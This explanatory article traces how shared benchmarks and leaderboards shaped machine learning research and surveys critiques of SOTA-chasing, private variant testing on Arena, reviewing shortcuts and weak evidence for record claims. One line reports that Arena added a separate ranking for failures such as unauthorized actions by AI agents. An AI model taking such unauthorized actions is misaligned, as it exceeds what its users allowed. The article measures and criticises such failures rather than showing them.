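# Leaderboard culture and the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores in machine learning research

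## How shared tests and public rankings came to guide machine learning research

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Its researchers settle many of their disagreements by running rival methods on the same test, publishing the scores, and treating the best score as the one to beat. This practice developed over roughly sixty years and has its own vocabulary. ImageNet, the best-known test in computer vision, can illustrate the terms.

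### The parts of a benchmark

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that paid workers labelled with the objects in them. In the yearly contest built on it, competitors used a *training set* of more than a million labelled images to teach their models to tell a thousand categories apart. The organisers held back the labels of a separate *test set*. A model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on the test set, so the test score measures whether what it learned carries over to new images. The *metric* is the rule that turns a model's answers into one number. ImageNet's usual metric in those years was the top-five error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses.

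*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a *benchmark* as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. This adoption is often haphazard. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), it usually starts when a team chooses a convenient dataset and its model does well. Later teams then have to report results on the same dataset if they want anyone to compare their work with the first team's. A dataset can become a benchmark this way without anyone deciding that it is the best test available.

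A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by their scores on a benchmark or, in some cases, by users' votes. The *state of the art*, or SOTA, is the best score reported so far, and the term also refers to the model that achieved it. A *baseline* is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one with. A typical paper has one table that lists the baselines by name alongside their scores and shows the new method's record score in bold.

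### From punched cards to a neutral referee

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punched cards, and tested other researchers' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but on the new cards its accuracy was 19.6%, according to Orr and Kang. Harder handwriting or an imperfect copy of the method might explain part of the gap, but nobody would have seen it without common data.

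Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe used the data to train his method on 40 of the writers and kept the other ten for testing. This is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

The practice did not spread far at first. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of AI, for decades gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, cite an official history in which DARPA's managers lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked.

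John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, considered speech recognition research close to fraud. In a letter published in 1969, three years after a pessimistic report on machine translation, he likened the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. To sell suckers, he wrote, "one uses deceit and offers glamor". He also criticized the field's methods. In the letter, which Language Log's *Authors vs. Speakers* (2011) reprints, the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or fails in some obscure way, and at the end "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained." Funding for computational linguistics then mostly stopped until the mid-1980s.

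DARPA returned to the field by funding measurement. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to a programme manager, Allen Sears, who in 1985 proposed a contest on data the competitors had not seen, with the grant going to the winner and every team required to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, ran the first such contest in 1987. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Raji and colleagues give a larger role to Fred Jelinek at IBM, who pressed for quantitative comparison in speech recognition and translation and whose company supplied data. Both institutions mattered, because IBM had a research group that already worked this way and DARPA had the money to make others do so.

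The arrangement became known as the *common task framework*, and it has three elements. The first is a public training dataset that includes the correct answers. The second is a set of enrolled competitors who share the task of finding a rule that predicts the answers for new examples. The third is a referee who keeps the test data hidden, scores each entry by the agreed metric and reports the result. In DARPA's programmes the referee was a government standards body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Language Log, NIST published its plan for a 1997 evaluation of speaker recognition well before the test, specifying the training data, the scoring and the format for results. Publishing the plan in advance stops a team from seeing its results and then choosing the test on which its system does best.

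The 1987 contest matched Carnegie Mellon University's system of hand-written linguistic rules against a hidden Markov model from the firm BBN, a statistical method that estimates the most likely words behind a stretch of sound. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", so most people were surprised when the model won narrowly. The next year five more teams joined, and it won decisively. Everyone knew that the metric, the share of words a system got right, was crude, but the contests settled a question that had been debated for years.

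The most obvious benefit of shared tests was that results could be compared. In face recognition, NIST reported that before its shared database of the 1990s, only a few algorithms had results on any common data, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Feedback also became much faster. Raji and colleagues, drawing on Church, contrast experiments that reported twice a year with systems that researchers could evaluate every hour. Each team could also see what last year's winner had done, so small improvements accumulated, though major breakthroughs remained rare. But researchers had less freedom. One compared it to being back in first grade, where the teacher tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over. Some laboratories nonetheless joined the evaluations without DARPA money.

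Supporting institutions followed. The University of California, Irvine started a repository of machine learning datasets in 1987. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding language technology back.

The public, live leaderboard owes much to Netflix. In 2006 the company, then a DVD rental service, released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its recommendation system's accuracy by 10%. More than 50,000 people took part. A public page showed each entry's score and its distance from the target, and competitors kept refreshing it in the last hours. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort.

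### Two records that changed the field

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network called AlexNet. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. AlexNet's top-five error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Neural networks had been out of favour for years, partly because they were slow and awkward to train. AlexNet's design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, and its main novelty was its size. Koch and Peterson note that training on graphics processors let the Toronto group go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million.

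Language research had a similar breakthrough six years later. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averages a model's scores on nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In October 2018, Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google presented BERT, a model that first learned from large amounts of ordinary text by guessing hidden words and was then trained briefly on each task. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

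Defenders of benchmarks have good cases like these in mind. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning has advanced. Both margins were too large to be explained by luck or a little extra tuning, and both results pointed to a general method that others could try on other problems. Most records offer neither a large margin nor a general method. A system that differs from its predecessor in five ways at once can top the same leaderboard with a gain of a few tenths of a point.

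### What the critics object to

*SOTA-chasing* is research that aims at a record score and adds little other knowledge. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, use the term for the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores, which they say displaces more promising work. Critics use the complaint to mean two different things, which have different remedies.

Some critics consider a record score weak evidence that a new model is better at anything people care about. A model can pick up statistical quirks of a dataset and fail on a simple problem from outside it. Test questions can also leak into training data, as happened when GLUE examples turned up in a dataset commonly used to train language models. Raji and colleagues question the *construct validity* of GLUE and ImageNet, meaning how well they measure the abilities they are said to measure. They argue that both are collections of whatever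 tasks and data were convenient, and that no finite collection of that kind could measure "general" language understanding or vision. They do not object to narrow tests of practical tasks such as transcribing speech, which is what the common task framework was for.

Other critics would object to the pursuit of records even if every score were exact. They argue that it displaces understanding, because researchers learn that a method wins but never find out why, or they pass over questions that no leaderboard covers. Better test sets would not fix this, and could make it worse by giving leaderboards more authority.

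Neither complaint is new. In *Automatic language and information processing*, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (2001) asked researchers to rethink the DARPA style of evaluation. She acknowledged the claim that such evaluations had raised performance but objected that they rested on very strong assumptions. In 2012 Kiri Wagstaff criticized the use of the Irvine repository, whose most popular datasets include measurements of iris flowers. Many researchers had tried to build the best iris or mushroom classifier, she wrote, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Her point applies to both complaints, since the scores measured nothing a botanist needed and the effort could have gone elsewhere.

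By 2017 the argument had reached NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, where Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award, compared current work on neural networks to alchemy. LeCun replied that dropping methods that work because theory has not caught up with them is like looking for lost car keys under the street light. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants theory first, but it does not address the narrower worry that the field gives too little reward for finding the theory later. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) still raises that worry in *Position*, while granting that benchmark-driven work has delivered real progress.

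### Koch and Peterson on unity and narrowing

Koch and Peterson make the fullest attempt to combine the successes and the complaints in one history. They draw on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, on archives, and on a count of 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

The founders of AI disagreed over whether intelligence was logic, human-like thought or brain-like learning, and computers were too weak to test any of these ideas on more than toy problems. Benchmarking let researchers bypass this dispute, because a team could succeed by predicting more accurately on data it had not seen, without persuading its rivals about the nature of mind. Talent and money could then go to the methods that worked, and outsiders could see progress.

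For about twenty years, researchers who used shared tests still worked with a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at some point, because their accuracy was fairly close with the data and computers of the time. Researchers also valued qualities besides accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Theorists of the period also valued efficiency and simplicity.

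AlexNet ended the rough parity among approaches. Koch and Peterson searched their papers for keywords tied to five approaches and estimated how fast each was producing new work. Neural network papers rose sharply in 2013. Output from the other approaches stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, a term for farming a single crop, and attribute it partly to benchmarking itself. If a contribution counts only when it sets a record, the safest career move is to make a small change to the current record-holder. Tables of accuracy largely replaced the learning curve. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because it almost guaranteed some improvement, while seeking an intellectual breakthrough did not.

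The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but they are much weaker evidence that benchmarking caused it. Neural networks would also have displaced their rivals if they were simply the better method, and keyword counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Benchmarking had also coexisted with a variety of methods for two decades. Koch and Peterson allow for this by giving major roles to cheap graphics processors, huge datasets and the technology companies that had both. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a loop in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy at which large neural networks excelled, and the opacity of those networks made them hard to judge by anything except a benchmark. This account seems more defensible than one with a single cause. Under it, the narrowing is also harder to undo, because reviewers may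 have little besides benchmark scores to judge the networks by.

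## What a leaderboard rewards and what its users need

Someone choosing a model for a product cares about accuracy, but also about running costs, speed, and how well the model handles unusual input. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses microeconomics to work out how far a ranking by accuracy departs from what such a person needs. The paper is about natural language processing (NLP), but little of its argument depends on language.

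### Two consumers of the same model

In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it, expressed as a number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both the leaderboard and the practitioner, meaning anyone who puts models to use, as consumers of models. They admit that this framing is unorthodox, but it lets them compare the leaderboard's utility function with the practitioner's. The two would be identical if the leaderboard perfectly represented its users.

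A leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank, whereas a practitioner's depends on the model's accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness and fairness. Practitioners weigh these qualities differently, so no single utility function fits them all. The argument requires only that improving one quality while the rest stay the same never lowers a practitioner's utility.

A leaderboard rewards a gain in accuracy only if it lifts the model past a competitor, whereas a practitioner benefits from any gain. Suppose the record on a task is 92% and a simple older method reaches 81%. A light model with 85% accuracy would suit many users, but it would rank far below the top of a crowded leaderboard, so the ranking would give nobody a reason to build it.

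Leaderboard rankings also leave out the cost of running a model. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, held records on several tasks, although most researchers could not have run it and OpenAI restricted access to it. Such a model can rank highly and still be useless to a practitioner. Finally, the ranking depends only on the test data, so a model that fails when someone rewords a question, or that works badly for one group of people, keeps its place unless the test includes those cases.

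A small example shows how much the weights matter. Model X has 92% accuracy and a latency (the wait for an answer) of 200 milliseconds, while Model Y has 85% accuracy and 20 milliseconds of latency. Suppose a user's utility is accuracy minus a penalty *c* for each millisecond of waiting.

| Model | Accuracy | Latency | Utility if *c* = 0.05 | Utility if *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92 | 200 ms | 92 − 10 = 82 | 92 − 2 = 90 |
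| Y | 85 | 20 ms | 85 − 1 = 84 | 85 − 0.2 = 84.8 |

An accuracy leaderboard ranks X above Y for every user. X is the better choice for a patient user, who might be sorting documents overnight, but an impatient user, who might be captioning live speech, should pick Y. Y becomes the better choice when the user's penalty for delay exceeds about 0.039 points per millisecond. Raising Y's accuracy to 88% would give both users three more points of utility from it, but Y would stay second on the leaderboard.

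No single ranking can suit both users, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require each entry to report its size, training time, latency and energy use. They also suggest reporting its performance for the worst-served group. Users could then re-rank the models with their own weights, or filter out any above a certain size. An organiser who wants a fixed ranking for one type of user, such as game programmers who need fast answers, could ask those users how much they would pay to cut latency from 200 to 100 milliseconds. The organiser could also infer the weights from the models people actually use, though few companies publish usage figures.

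### Cheap models came anyway

People built more efficient models without any reward from a leaderboard, which is an obvious difficulty for this argument. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. ELECTRA matched BERT-style models on GLUE with much less training. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky bring up both cases themselves, and claim only that such models would attract more interest if leaderboards rewarded them. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how many useful models are missing.

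Developers and their customers pay for computation whether or not a ranking counts it, so the market already rewards low cost. The argument for including robustness and fairness in rankings seems stronger, because a buyer sees the bill every month but may never notice errors that occur on rare inputs or affect other people.

Leaderboards have changed most in their treatment of cost. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a site that ranks models by users' votes, now shows prices beside its scores. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), users can see the price per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) and the longest input each model accepts, and can choose which columns to display.

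A price per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models, began reporting the average cost, time and tokens per task for every model on its main index in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. Average times ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the slowest of the leading models and took about twice as long as Opus 4.8 because it wrote so much more.

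The headline rank still leaves out cost. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis combined nine tests of ability in its index and plotted cost and time on separate charts. The score does reflect some aspects of reliability. Under Artificial Analysis's methodology, made-up answers lower a model's score, and on one test of office software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while doing it. Arena instead added a separate ranking in October for failures such as unauthorized actions by AI agents, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

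### Publishing the best of many tries

Extra columns help little if the rank itself is inflated. On Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports, turns these votes into scores and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their direct contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The method assumes that each model's results are a fair sample of its performance. A developer who tests several versions in private and publishes only the best one breaks this assumption.

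Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured score differs from the true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant is as likely to score too low as too high, but the highest of the ten scores is too low only if all ten are, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will on average be about 15 points too high. With two variants it would be about 6 points too high, and with 27 about 20.

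Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025 and reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 private model variants there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April. Meta had 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to reveal the scores of the variants they dropped.

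Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Their other complaint is that developers have very unequal access to data. Developers can collect the requests that visitors send to their models and train on them. The critics estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, whereas the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. The operators had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

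Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training versions of one model with different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned to suit Arena.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing how rarely one of their models appeared.

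### The operators' reply and the new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any developer. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that big laboratories submit more models because they make more. It also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It objected that the ArenaHard result came from 500 fixed requests judged by a language model, and so did not show what would happen with human voters.

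Some of the dispute is about which models count as open. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and said the correct figure was 40.9%. But the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. The two sides also agree more than they seem to about the identical copies. LMArena pointed out that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. That is true, and a developer exploits this kind of chance by publishing only the higher score.

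They disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the paper's two figures imply about 27 and 65. The margins of error on the identical copies, roughly 21 points either way, suggest about 11. Luck alone therefore probably added some 10 to 20 points for a developer with 27 variants, which is far less than 100 but enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the table.

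Larger gains would require real differences between the variants. LMArena doesn't object to such differences, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means best at pleasing Arena's voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version tuned to human preferences, and it differed substantially from the model Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

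LMArena's main defence was that the excess fades as new votes arrive after release. If a score is 15 points too high by luck, adding an equal number of new votes does cut the excess in half. But new votes don't correct for tailoring, because the new voters are likely to have much the same tastes as the old ones.

The operators promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only for developers who had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under a broader but vaguer rule introduced in September 2025, Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive.

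Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), as updated in April, does neither. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw the variants they do not like. They still receive conversation data from these tests. Arena did accept the request for a public list of retired models, and it does not let developers halt the test of a model that is already public.

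### Researchers who distrust the rankings

Even an inflated ranking could be useful to people who read it with care. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral. Three worked in NLP, two in human–computer interaction, two in systems or privacy, and one in another area. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they described how they choose models and what they thought of leaderboards based on fixed tests and leaderboards based on votes. One researcher coded all the transcripts for common themes.

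Seven of the eight participants said that developers can game fixed tests, and five raised the manipulation of votes. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight distrusted the rankings yet kept using them as a rough guide, and call this a paradox. There is little contradiction in it, because a noisy ranking is good enough to shorten a list of candidates. One participant, who compared a ranking to a "prior", used it that way.

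The evidence that all eight behaved this way is also weak. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one said they had never checked a ranking. Only three described using leaderboards to narrow their choice, and some of the others may have formed their opinions during the interview. Seven said they chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Leaderboards could still have influenced them indirectly if those colleagues had looked at one.

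All eight interviewees preferred rankings based on votes, partly because a percentage on an unfamiliar test meant little to them. Seven wanted leaderboards to show costs, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed. Five wanted separate scores for different tasks, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure.

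## How papers and peer reviewers treat record scores

NLP researchers told Sadeghi and colleagues that reviewers expect comparisons with the state of the art. Reviewers have real power over these researchers because machine learning work is published mainly at yearly conferences, where a few volunteers read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. A record score is one of the easiest things in a paper for them to check, much easier than whether the paper explains the record correctly.

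### Gains with no known source

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits in the field's papers, drawing several examples from their own work. Some papers present speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a popular training technique, attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without defining the term precisely enough to test the claim, and later authors repeated it as fact. Some papers use mathematics to impress reviewers rather than to inform readers. Others overstate results with terms such as "dermatologist-level" for a program that had done well only on test images much like its training images. The fourth habit, failing to identify what produced a gain, matters most for leaderboards.

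Suppose a team makes three changes to an existing model and accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. An ablation study would remove the changes one at a time. If accuracy falls back to 80% without the first change and stays at 83% without either of the others, the first change produced the whole gain. Without those experiments, readers will assume that they need all three changes, and the team will get credit for three improvements when it has found only one. Removing changes one at a time can still mislead if two of them have the same effect, because accuracy will fall only when both are removed. Testing every combination would catch this, but it takes eight training runs for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

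Sometimes none of the changes is responsible for the improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is a study by Gábor Melis and colleagues of models that predict the next word in a text. A series of papers had reported improvements and credited them to complicated new network designs. Melis and colleagues found that the gains came from better hyper-parameter tuning, the search for the training settings that give the best score. When they compared all the designs on equal terms, a standard LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored highest.

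Researchers can easily produce such a false improvement without cheating. Suppose an old and a new design are equally good, and the accuracy of each across training settings is normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of half a point. The researchers try 50 settings for their new design and keep the best, but run the old design once, with settings someone else chose. The best of 50 will average about 81.1%, so the new design will appear about 1.1 points better. The winning score may be genuine, and others may be able to reproduce it with the same settings, but crediting the design for the gain would be a mistake. An ablation study may not reveal this mistake if the researchers never run the same search for the old design.

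Weak baselines can also hide how easy a test is. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of a dataset built to test whether models could understand news articles. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several sentences. Simple networks and even linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the text, beat the elaborate models from earlier papers.

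Liao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 survey papers for *Are We Learning Yet?* and found much the same failures reported in areas from computer vision to recommender systems, including unfair comparisons with baselines and overuse of the same test data. This shows that the problem is widespread, but we can't use critical surveys to estimate what share of ordinary papers have it. Lipton and Steinhardt don't estimate that share either. They picked their examples by hand and describe their belief that the habits are spreading as speculation.

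They also concede that the 2012 AlexNet paper is a serious counter-example. It proposed several techniques at once with no ablation studies, and later work found some of them unnecessary. But the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Some readers of their draft argued more generally that a fast, messy literature may produce more progress than a slow, clean one. In economics, for example, high standards can keep a single paper in review for years.

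Lipton and Steinhardt reply that the extra work is often only a few days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should set the standards aside if an idea cannot otherwise be shared. This is convincing for a small model with a gain of a few tenths of a point, where the claimed cause may well be wrong and is easy to check. It is less convincing for a model that takes months and a large budget to train, and Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that computing costs can make ablation impractical. Researchers who train such a model can still say that they do not know which change mattered.

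### Why reviewers ask whether a paper beats the record

Lipton and Steinhardt think part of the trouble is that reviewers excuse weak arguments when results are strong. Conferences usually review a paper only once before deciding on it. A reviewer who rejects a paper with a record score and a poor explanation can't be sure the authors will fix the explanation before submitting elsewhere, so accepting it can seem the best option. The field's rapid growth since 2012 has made this worse by leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. New reviewers may demand a novel design, and tired ones may fall back on a checklist. Press attention and investment are further rewards, and some start-ups have raised money on the strength of a single paper.

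Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" For example, two teams might report the same improvement. The first tests three ideas separately and reports that only one works. The second combines all three and runs no ablations. The first team has learned more, but its paper contains one simple idea and two failures, while the second team's paper seems to offer three innovations. A reviewer who prefers the second paper penalises the first team for its extra experiments.

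In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) think that the task of reviewing itself pushes reviewers towards shortcuts. Conferences ask them to rank papers of different kinds, which has no correct answer. A new dataset with a thin evaluation may compete with a careful experiment on a narrow topic. At a 2006 networking conference, the organisers assigned up to nine additional reviewers to each disputed paper, and the comparisons reportedly drove the reviewers nearly insane. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. "Does it beat the state of the art?" is an attractive substitute for "How good is this paper?" because a reviewer can answer it by looking at one table.

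This shortcut works badly for papers whose contribution is a cheaper, simpler or more interpretable method. It also forces authors to keep rerunning comparisons, because a new record can make their experiments outdated before they submit. Church and Kordoni also name poor reviewing as a root cause of SOTA-chasing. Rogers and Augenstein, however, argue from experience and general findings about human judgment, and they did not count how often NLP reviewers use the shortcut.

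Reviewers' workload, which encourages shortcuts, has grown. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) is the shared reviewing platform for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in NLP. It had 10,518 submissions and 8,633 qualified reviewers in January 2026, and 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers by May. At three reviews per paper, the average load would have risen from about 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per person in four months. The organisers responded by relaxing the requirements for reviewers and giving more work to authors with several submissions, and admitted that the quality of reviews might suffer.

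ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), announced in September, limits the number of papers under review to what the available reviewers can handle. For each submission, authors must name a qualified person who will review or chair, or enter a lottery for any spare places. An author may submit at most 20 papers per round, and at most five as first author. These limits should ease the pressure on reviewers, but they don't directly change what reviewers look for.

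### How common the shortcut is

In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in 684 reviews of 476 papers submitted to ARR in 2022. GPT-4 searched the reviewers' lists of weaknesses and picked out 1,776 passages that might match a shortcut in ARR's guidelines, such as "the topic is too niche" or "the results do not surpass the latest SOTA". Two doctoral students labelled 500 of these passages, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements.

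The most common shortcut was to ask for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. "Not SOTA" was not among the top three, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers mostly reject papers explicitly for missing a record. It was more frequent among the other 1,276 passages, which a specially trained language model labelled. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that fast progress, which quickly makes records obsolete, may explain the increase. But all the reviews came from the same year, so the difference cannot be a trend over time. It may reflect how the model applied the labels.

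The categories are also hard to apply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two students was only 0.31 with ARR's original wording and 0.52 after the team expanded the descriptions and added examples. A reviewer who wants to see a record may also ask for a comparison with a newer model, which could count as an extra experiment, or give a low score without mentioning the record. The count therefore probably misses some of the pressure that authors feel, though nothing in it indicates that the missing part is large.

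Lipton and Steinhardt favor ablation studies, but these are extra experiments, and requests for extra experiments are a common complaint about reviewers. ARR's guidelines resolve most of this conflict by tying the request to the paper's claim. If a paper credits a gain to a new design, a reviewer can fairly ask for the experiment that isolates the design. If the paper claims only that its system works, the reviewer can suggest that experiment, but its absence is no reason to reject the paper.

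### Claims of a record and their evidence

Authors clearly believe the phrase "state of the art" helps them. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large conferences for the phrase and its abbreviations.

| Conference | Abstracts with the phrase, 2021 | Abstracts with the phrase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53.3% | 41.2% |
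| AAAI (AI in general) | 36.8% | 36.4% |
| ACL (language) | 32.7% | 19.7% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22.3% | 23.4% |

Across the six conferences, the number of such abstracts more than doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974. But the total number of accepted papers grew faster, so the share with such abstracts fell from 33% to 29%. The share fell most at CVPR and ACL, where it had been among the highest in 2021.

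Oh treats these figures as counts of claims and warns that they may be too low, since the search would miss wording such as "our model achieves the best performance". They may also be too high, because the search includes abstracts that only compare a method with state-of-the-art models or report how those models fail. Because the search covered only accepted papers, it cannot show whether using the phrase improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

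The rest of Oh's paper covers what is needed to claim that one model is better than another. Most multi-task benchmarks rank models by their average score, and readers tend to assume that the winner is better by a meaningful amount, that it wins on most tasks, and that its lead does not depend on a few of them. Oh tests each assumption for pairs of models. The *effect size*, which is the average difference between two models divided by the standard deviation of that difference across tasks, should exceed 0.2. The *win rate*, the share of tasks on which the higher-ranked model does better, should exceed 60%. The *breakdown point*, the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the ranking, should exceed 20%.

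Suppose Model A beats Model B by 10 points on one task and loses by one point on each of four others. A's average is 1.2 points higher, which puts it first. A passes the effect size test, at about 0.24. It fails the other two because its win rate is only 20% and removing the task it won would put B ahead. An abstract could truthfully report that A has the best average, but a reader who concluded that A is generally better would be wrong about four of the five tasks.

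Oh applied the tests to ten public rankings, some of which were variants of the same benchmark, and compared every pair among up to 20 leading models on each. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a benchmark for forecasting time series. With the same forecasting models and datasets, the share was 62% when the metric was average error instead of average squared error, which gives more weight to a few large mistakes. Failure rates on MMLU were similar with 7 subjects and with all 57, so adding tasks did not help much.

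About 52% of all 1,702 pairs failed at least one of three tests, so Oh is narrowly correct that more than half do. In four of the ten rankings, fewer than half of the pairs failed. A failure doesn't always mean that the ranking is wrong. If one model is excellent at mathematics and another at history, their scores will differ from task to task even if every score is exact. Oh leaves open whether the failures come from weak evidence or from the variety of tasks, but in either case "best on average" is more accurate than "best".

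Oh asks authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and to report win rates and effect sizes alongside the average. Oh also wants reviewers to check whether the wording fits the numbers and to hesitate before asking for a comparison with the latest SOTA, and wants conferences to add these points to their checklists. These changes require no new experiments, so they take much less work than ablation. They also solve less, because a model that wins on every task passes all three tests even if its whole advantage comes from better tuning.

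### What the rules say and what reviewers do

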